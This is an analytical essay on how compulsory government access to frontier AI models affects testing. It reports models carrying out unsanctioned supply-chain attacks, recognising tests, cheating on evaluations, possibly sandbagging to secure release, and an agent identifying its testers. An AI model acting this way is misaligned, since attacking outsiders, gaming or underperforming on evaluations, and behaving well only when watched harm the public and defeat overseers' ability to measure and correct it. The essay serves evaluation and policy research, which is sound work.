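The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they were also far more likely to say they might be in a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct 45% of the time, and the later models did so much more often. Anthropic may have made the later models better behaved, or better at noticing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI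 disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the drop in attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

Suppose Opus 5 never attacked in tests it recognised. If it attacked in 60% of the others, matching Mythos 5's rate, it would have had to recognise more than 98% of the tests to bring its overall rate down to 1%. If it recognised only 80%, its rate in the others would be 5%, which is much lower than Mythos 5's but five times its own overall rate. A real improvement that the test exaggerates therefore seems more likely than no improvement. But near-perfect recognition is possible, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

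The models' stated reasons don't show whether they had become better behaved or were trying to impress their testers. In either case, a model would say that an attack was harmful and outside its task.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model may behave better when it thinks its conduct is being judged, but a model that thinks nothing is real may take actions it would avoid if it thought people could get hurt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests that the institute ran before the model's public release, in which Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. But in 89% of runs of the replay study, Astra stated that its tools' results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate the danger.

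Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model writes that it is in a simulation. Models have also written this when dealing with real people and real systems. OpenAI found signs of this belief in 0.76% of the real work its models did inside the company. Mythos 5 claimed to be in a simulation when it carried out an attack in July, so a tester who always accepted that explanation would have excused the attack.

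### Cheating and identifying the tester

A week before AISI discovered the incident, it reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats reaches the answer in a way the testers didn't intend, which can raise its score without showing the skill they wanted to measure. A model that sandbags deliberately underperforms, so its score can hide a skill it has. An institute that saw only the scores could therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities, so it has to read the transcripts and decide whether an unintended solution is a flaw in the test or evidence of a different dangerous ability.

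The cheating also suggests that today's models are more inclined to seek high scores than to hide their abilities, which is consistent with what Järviniemi and colleagues inferred about Mythos 5. But a model that seeks high scores in most tests could still sandbag in one where it had a reason to.

An experiment that AISI described in April 2026 showed that an agent could also identify who was testing it. The institute placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed-off environment on its research platform and tried to conceal the agent's location. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can tell a government is testing it could in principle behave well only for that government. The experiment did not show that any model had changed its behaviour because it had identified its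 tester.

### What compulsion might change

No experiment has compared how models behave under compulsory and voluntary access, so anyone predicting the effect of compulsion has to infer it from studies like these.

A compulsory test may be easier for models to recognise if companies press for predictability, as American banks did with their stress tests, and the test becomes fixed and public. Li and colleagues found that three leading models classified transcripts from several established benchmarks as tests more than 83% of the time on average. An official test that kept the same format for years could become just as recognisable, especially once descriptions of it had entered the models' training data. In the example at the start, raising recognition from 80% to 98% cut the misbehaviour that testers saw by nine-tenths.

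This risk comes from predictable tests, so voluntary testing carries it too. AISI publishes much of its testing software, and an agent identified the institute even though no statute was involved. A law that let testers change their scenarios might add little to the risk.

Compulsory access could also give a model more reason to distort its test results. If officials can block a release, a model that prefers to be released has a reason to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities and to behave well on tests of conduct. It could have learned about the law in training. But a voluntary regime can create the same motive, because a developer's own safety policy may delay a launch after a worrying result, and a model could learn about that policy too. The motive looks weak for now because current models seem eager to complete the task in front of them, but developers keep changing how they train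 models.

However, a legal duty could give testers material that helps them detect these problems. Earlier checkpoints would be especially useful for cases like the newer Claude models. If attacks had already become rare in a checkpoint that couldn't yet recognise the test, better training would be the more likely explanation. If attacks became rare only after recognition improved, testers would have reason to distrust the final score.

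Reasoning records matter just as much. Järviniemi and colleagues say that reading the models' reasoning was crucial to understanding the July incident. They had the full reasoning of all eight models in the replay, including three from OpenAI, whereas AISI's researchers could not read GPT-5's reasoning for the earlier sabotage study. Britain passed no AI law between the two studies, so AISI evidently gained this deeper access by agreement, though a statute would make it more dependable.

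The law might add more by giving testers access to a model's internals. Testers could then suppress the signal linked to recognising a test and see whether the attacks came back. If Opus 5.5 still refused to attack, that would be much stronger evidence of good conduct than its score of zero. Testers could also train copies of a model to reveal hidden abilities, as in the auditing game.

A developer's records of real use would help testers build more convincing tests and measure how often a model mistakes a real customer's conversation for a test. Li and colleagues took their real conversations from public sources, and admit that these are unlikely to match any company's traffic. AISI had to rely on its own staff's use of Claude Code. However, a developer's records contain people's private conversations, and an unreleased model has no records of its own, so testers would have to use an earlier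 model's.

Having to pass an official test might encourage a developer to train its model to stop mentioning tests. Measured test awareness would then fall, even though the model recognised tests as well as before. Testers who had only the finished model could easily mistake this for progress. They would have a better chance of noticing that the model still recognised tests if they had an earlier checkpoint or access to the model's internals.

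### An experiment on the stakes

Researchers could test part of this argument without waiting for a law. They could give one model a mixture of hacking tasks and harmless programming tasks of similar difficulty, with a short background note before most attempts. The note would state whether the law required the test or the developer had agreed to it, and whether a high score on hacking would delay the model's release. Four groups of attempts would each get one combination of these statements, and a fifth group would have no note.

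*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) is a partial precedent. Its prompt warned a model that testers would judge it dangerous and shut it down if it seemed too competent. But the prompt also told the model to get as many answers wrong as possible, so the result doesn't show whether the warning alone would have made the model underperform. The new experiment's notes should state the consequences and let the model decide what to do.

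| Result on the hacking tasks | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Scores are the same with every note | The model does not respond to these stakes, or does not believe the notes |
| Scores fall when a high score would delay release, whatever the legal basis | The stakes matter, and a voluntary test with the same power over release would have the same problem |
| Scores fall only when the law requires the test and a high score would delay release | Compulsion makes the model respond to the stakes |
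| Scores fall whenever the law requires the test | The legal duty matters by itself |

Scores on the harmless tasks would show whether the model was hiding a particular ability or the notes were distracting it. If it normally solved half the hacking tasks, researchers would need about 390 attempts with each note to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 10 percentage points, and nearly 1,600 to detect a fall of 5 points. They would need somewhat more in practice, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. Running that many attempts is feasible for short tasks but expensive for simulated network attacks that last for hours.

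If a model underperforms, researchers should also retrain a copy of it on a correct example and repeat the experiment. This would show whether the remedy from the auditing game works when a model's own reasoning leads it to underperform, which Taylor and colleagues could not establish with password-locked models.

Because the model learns from the notes that it is being tested, the experiment would measure how it reacts to the stakes, not whether it recognises a test on its own. A more demanding version would leave out the notes and train copies of the model on invented news articles about the law, which is closer to how a model would learn about a real law. A reassuring result from either version would apply only to the model tested, so an institute would have to repeat the experiment with each new generation.

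## How access powers can be written to keep results informative

Many of the losses described so far depend on details that a legislature could change. For instance, it could let testers keep their tasks secret or stop a regulator from using an engineer's remark against the company. If careful drafting prevented those losses, a government could compel access and still learn as much from each test as it would from a voluntary one. The European Union has already written its access powers into binding rules, so they are a good place to check whether drafting can do this, although they are too new to show how they work in practice.

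### What Article 2 lets the Commission demand

Article 2 of the European Commission's implementing regulation describes the employee-level access the Commission can demand. This may include access to the model's weights, its source code, and the machines that host it, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs.

Employee-level access mainly helps against concealment. Testers who have the weights can retrain a copy on a few correct examples, the method that worked best against models built to underperform in AISI's auditing game. But under Article 2 the access has to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so a developer could argue that a test of hacking skill requires only queries. New employees also learn a lot by asking colleagues, but Article 2 covers only systems and doesn't oblige staff to answer testers' questions.

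The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". This requirement addresses grudging compliance, such as a slow connection or a low limit on queries. Charnock and colleagues point out that such limits can leave testers with too few results to be statistically meaningful. The Commission can set minimum speeds. If the developer's servers process 100 tokens a second, one attempt at a task that uses 50 million tokens takes almost six days. At 1,000 tokens a second, it takes about 14 hours.

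But a ban on obstacles doesn't require developers to help testers. A developer that knows which tools suit its model and keeps quiet has arguably not impeded anyone, and the Commission would struggle to prove what the developer's engineers knew. A law could partly address this by requiring the developer to report its own best score on a shared set of tasks and explain how it got that score. If the developer reached 70% and the testers only 50%, the testers would know that they were missing something. This works only if the developer tried hard to get a high score, and a duty to disclose results can discourage it from trying.

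The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging that would record its tests, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Without those records, a developer can't train its next model on the testers' questions. The developer could still send the Commission's questions to a weaker model, but testers could reduce this risk by running the weights on machines they control.

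Switching off the logs prevents teaching to the test, but it has two drawbacks. Engineers who can't see the test can't notice that the testers are using clumsy tools and tell them so. Theft of the model also becomes harder to detect. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions to protect against someone copying the model. An independent body could protect both the test and the model by keeping the log and opening it only when there is evidence of a leak, but the developer would have to trust that body.

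### Secret tasks and the right model

A statute could let testers change their tasks without notice. In the United States, that would be hard to combine with binding standards. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that an agency revising binding requirements normally has to invite comments and give reasons for each change. A legislature could reduce the conflict by having the testers publish the dangers they test for and their general methods, while keeping individual tasks secret until they are retired. Outside experts with security clearance could check the tasks in the meantime. A developer would still have to accept results from a test it had never seen, so if it disputed a finding, it could fairly ask for a second team to repeat the test, although each repeat would take staff away from testing another model.

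Testers also need to know that the public will get the model they tested. They could calculate a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and require the developer to confirm that the released model has the same one. The fingerprint wouldn't cover filters or standing instructions, so testers should also buy ordinary accounts after release and repeat some harmless tasks that no filter would block. If the tested version solved 60 of 100 tasks and the public version solved 40, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time between equally capable versions.

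Frequent updates make it harder to decide when a model needs a new test. A law could require one only when a model's abilities had risen by a set amount, say 10 percentage points on a standard set of tasks. But if the law measured each update against the one before, a developer could release several 5-point improvements without triggering a test. The law should measure each update against the last version that the institute tested.

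Retests after release and comparisons with early checkpoints both depend on the developer keeping old copies of the model, including versions with safeguards turned off. Article 2 doesn't mention earlier checkpoints, and a developer that has deleted them can't hand them over. A duty to keep them would be easy to write, but each stored copy would add to the risk of theft.

Developers have begun to offer earlier access voluntarily, but in vague terms. In *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's September announcement named no partner and set no access terms. A statute could set specific terms for such access, though a test halfway through training reveals less about the finished product.

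### Protecting what engineers say

In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for direct, candid, one-on-one conversations between evaluators and the relevant staff, which are missing from Article 2. A law could require a company to make its engineers available and forbid it to send a lawyer or manager with them, but it could not make the engineers volunteer information. An engineer without a lawyer might also say less for fear of personal liability.

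Another reason for caution is that, under European procedure, an engineer who volunteers a document can't count on keeping it from the employer's lawyers. Once the Commission sends a developer its preliminary findings in a penalty case, it must generally show the developer the documents those findings mention, with confidential parts removed. The developer's outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full file. People who voluntarily supply documents for such a case accept that the Commission may share them like this, although in exceptional circumstances it can withhold a document if disclosure would do too much harm. The rule is fair to the accused company, which needs to see the evidence against it.

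Legislators could instead make anything staff volunteer during a test inadmissible as evidence for a fine, much as American aviation rules protect pilots who report their mistakes. A company might then confess a breach to testers so that nobody could use the confession. To prevent this, the law could protect the statement but let the regulator prove the same breach from other documents. Company lawyers would still worry that the statement could lead the regulator to those documents. Barring evidence found that way would reassure them but make real offences harder to punish.

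In the earlier example, the company had told the regulator that its model could not carry out a network attack, but an engineer knew that it could. Keeping the engineer's remark secret would do little to protect the company, since the improved test score would still contradict its statement. The law could protect developers better by letting them correct earlier statements without penalty for, say, 30 days after a test. Some companies would then take less care over their first statements, so the law should still punish deliberate lies.

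Separating the testing institute from the body that imposes fines would make these protections more believable. Under the EU's rules the Commission both tests and fines. The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to stay out of enforcement, but its paper also reports a funding gap that could make this difficult. By 2024 the government had allocated £400 million to AISI up to the end of the decade, and £10 million to start building existing regulators' AI capabilities. A regulator with so little expertise might need the testers' help to understand a test report well enough to challenge a company's account of it, which would draw the testers into enforcement.

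### Independence and publication

Under the Forum's other conditions, companies should use several evaluators and let them disclose their disagreements. Evaluators should not have other significant business with the company or receive payment that depends on their findings, and they need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding.

Companies' own arrangements fall short of this. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in September that it would embed evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm it is paying at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding assistant. Anthropic itself said the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist. The EU's rules would make such an appointment difficult, because the Commission must consider any contracts between an expert and a developer over at least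 the previous 12 months. A strict rule would shrink the pool of experts, since many people who know these models best have worked for the companies that make them. Khan thinks a government evaluator will have to hire from the leading labs, and so needs rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods between jobs.

A government institute meets the payment condition more easily than a private firm, but it may fail the openness condition. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations days after the June 2026 executive order. A law could require a public summary of every test, including what access the testers had, and let officials remove only dangerous details.

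The Forum would let companies request cuts only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Many of Anthropic's cuts to METR's report would probably qualify, so an independent party would need to apply the condition. Khan suggests having an adjudicator for disputed redactions and giving the regulator a complete, confidential version.

### What a result should trigger

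A milder response to a bad result could make developers more willing to look for problems. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of a delay costing 100 deterred a developer from running an internal test worth 10 to it. Suppose a dangerous result led instead to stronger filters and a staged release, costing 40. The expected loss would fall from 20 to 8, so the developer would run the test.

Developers would also have to expect to lose more by hiding a danger than by revealing it. If retests after release caught a quarter of hidden dangers, the loss for a developer that was caught would have to exceed 160. If they caught 80%, a loss of just over 50 would be enough. Governments can therefore spend more on retesting and rely less on the harsh penalties that make companies defensive.

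Mild consequences suit dangers that a developer can fix or contain, but not a model that attacks outsiders on its own initiative or one whose weights will be public, because filters would do little in either case. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving governments the authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. A law could reserve that power for dangers with no adequate remedy, so that developers have less reason to hide the rest. Officials should also base the decision on several kinds of evidence, since developers have an obvious incentive to tune a model to any single score that decides its launch.

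### A mandatory test with an expiry date

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the proposal on which Khan was commenting, would separate compulsory testing from the power to stop a release. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, developers of the most capable models would have to let it evaluate those models before public release. CAISI would examine each model's abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. It could recommend changes but not block the launch, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline because of a lack of staff or equipment or "other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

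Khan argues that an evaluator that can't withhold permission is a well-funded government red team with a disclosure rule. She considers this workable for most risks but not for the most catastrophic ones, because liability after a disaster would not undo it. That is a good argument about preventing harm, but a developer also has less reason to deceive testers who have no veto. The developer would still care about the findings because it would have to publish them.

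The deadline is harder to defend. Khan writes that the regime "binds least when capacity is thinnest". OpenAI and Anthropic launched five models in September 2026. If five arrived together and CAISI could complete only two thorough evaluations in 30 days, three would reach the public without a complete test. A developer that feared a bad result could also raise the chance of a missed deadline by sending a faulty version of its model or answering questions slowly.

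Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. With an extra 30 days, CAISI could test two more of the five models, but one would still go untested, and the queue would keep growing if new models arrived faster than CAISI could test them. The extension would also penalise developers for the government's lack of staff. It would work better if the testing period began only when the testers had working access. A developer that took 20 days to supply a usable safeguards-off version would then delay its own release by 20 days instead of reducing the time for testing.

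OpenAI's proposal includes a partial remedy, which is to bar federal agencies from using advanced models that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. Read literally, that would exclude a model released after a missed deadline unless another recognised evaluator had tested it. A developer that wanted government customers would then have a reason to help CAISI finish.

Another American plan would avoid relying on a single test before launch. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes an October outline from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which calls for "continuous" testing by government and outside groups. Continuous testing would catch changes after release, and an unfinished test would not lapse, but it would require far more staff. Enforcement is also undecided, although an aide said it could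 include civil or criminal penalties, so nobody can yet tell how tempted developers would be to game the tests.

### How many models the testers can afford to test

The wording of an access power cannot give an institute more staff or computing power than its budget allows, and a test with too little computing power can substantially underestimate a model. In work on computing budgets published in July 2026, UK AISI found that models solved about 8% of its narrower hacking tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, it estimated that leading models could complete, 80% of the time, tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased that to roughly 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the larger limit than older ones, so a test with a fixed limit will underestimate models more as they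 improve.

The extra tokens are affordable for now. Suppose an institute pays $5 per million tokens and gives a model five attempts at each of 100 tasks. The tests would cost $6,250 at 2.5 million tokens per attempt and $125,000 at 50 million. At the higher figure, testing 60 models a year would cost $7.5 million. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and she expects expert staff and classified computing facilities to strain that budget more than running models. The tokens may not stay affordable, because UK AISI says that tasks which take a person a week can require billions of them. At one billion tokens per attempt, the same tests would cost $2.5 million per model, or $150 million a year for 60 models.

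A larger token limit isn't always better. The AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that a limit set too high wastes money on tokens that don't improve the estimate, and models gained little from extra tokens on a set of health questions. AISI is therefore trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when more computing stops extending what a model can do. Similarly, a law could let testers continue until scores stopped rising, up to a maximum, rather than guarantee only a number of days. If scores were still rising at the maximum, the report would have to describe them as a lower bound on the model's ability.

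A duty to test every model would leave testers less time for each one. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, or about 15 a year. Suppose an institute has 600 weeks of staff time a year for testing, and developers release 60 models, 10 of them dangerous. Assume that testers have a 90% chance of finding the danger in a dangerous model if they spend 40 weeks on it, and a 50% chance if they spend 10.

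| How the institute uses 600 weeks | Dangerous models that get the main test | Chance of finding each danger | Dangers found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 weeks on each of the 15 most capable models | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |
| 10 weeks on each of the 60 models | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 2 weeks on each of the 60, then 40 more on the 12 most worrying | 9 | 90% | 8.1 |

Under these assumptions, testing every model equally finds the fewest dangers, even though no developer has hidden anything. A short screen followed by full tests finds the most, but only if the screen selects at least nine of the ten dangerous models. If it selects eight, this approach does no better than testing the most capable models, and if it selects seven, it does worse. The law should therefore give testers a right of access to every model without requiring them to test each one in full. Testers could also pick a few low-scoring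 models at random for a full test, so that no developer could be sure of avoiding one by passing the screen.

### The security cost of deep access

Deep access makes tests more informative but also gives thieves and spies more targets. Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They rated the ability to alter a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, because an intruder could use it to remove safety controls or plant a hidden trigger. Asking the model questions was among the least risky, although even that could help someone build an imitation. The ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates of theft. Google supported the project. The report covered only private evaluators, but a government institute holding the same files would face many of the same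 attacks.

The riskiest kind of access, permission to alter the model, is also among the most useful, because testers need it to retrain the model or suppress its internal sign that it is in a test. They can reduce the danger by altering a separate copy on isolated machines and deleting it afterwards, so their changes don't reach the product. But while the copy exists, it may be more dangerous than the public model, because the testers have deliberately brought out its hidden abilities. Hurel and colleagues recall that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

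The risk of a leak would grow if several governments had compulsory powers. If each institute had a 2% chance of leaking a model in a given year, five institutes would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one leak that year. Testers could instead use the weights on the developer's premises, which would leave fewer copies to steal but make it easier for the company to watch them work. Governments could also accept one another's results, but each would then depend on tests it had not run and would lose the chance to catch another institute's mistakes.
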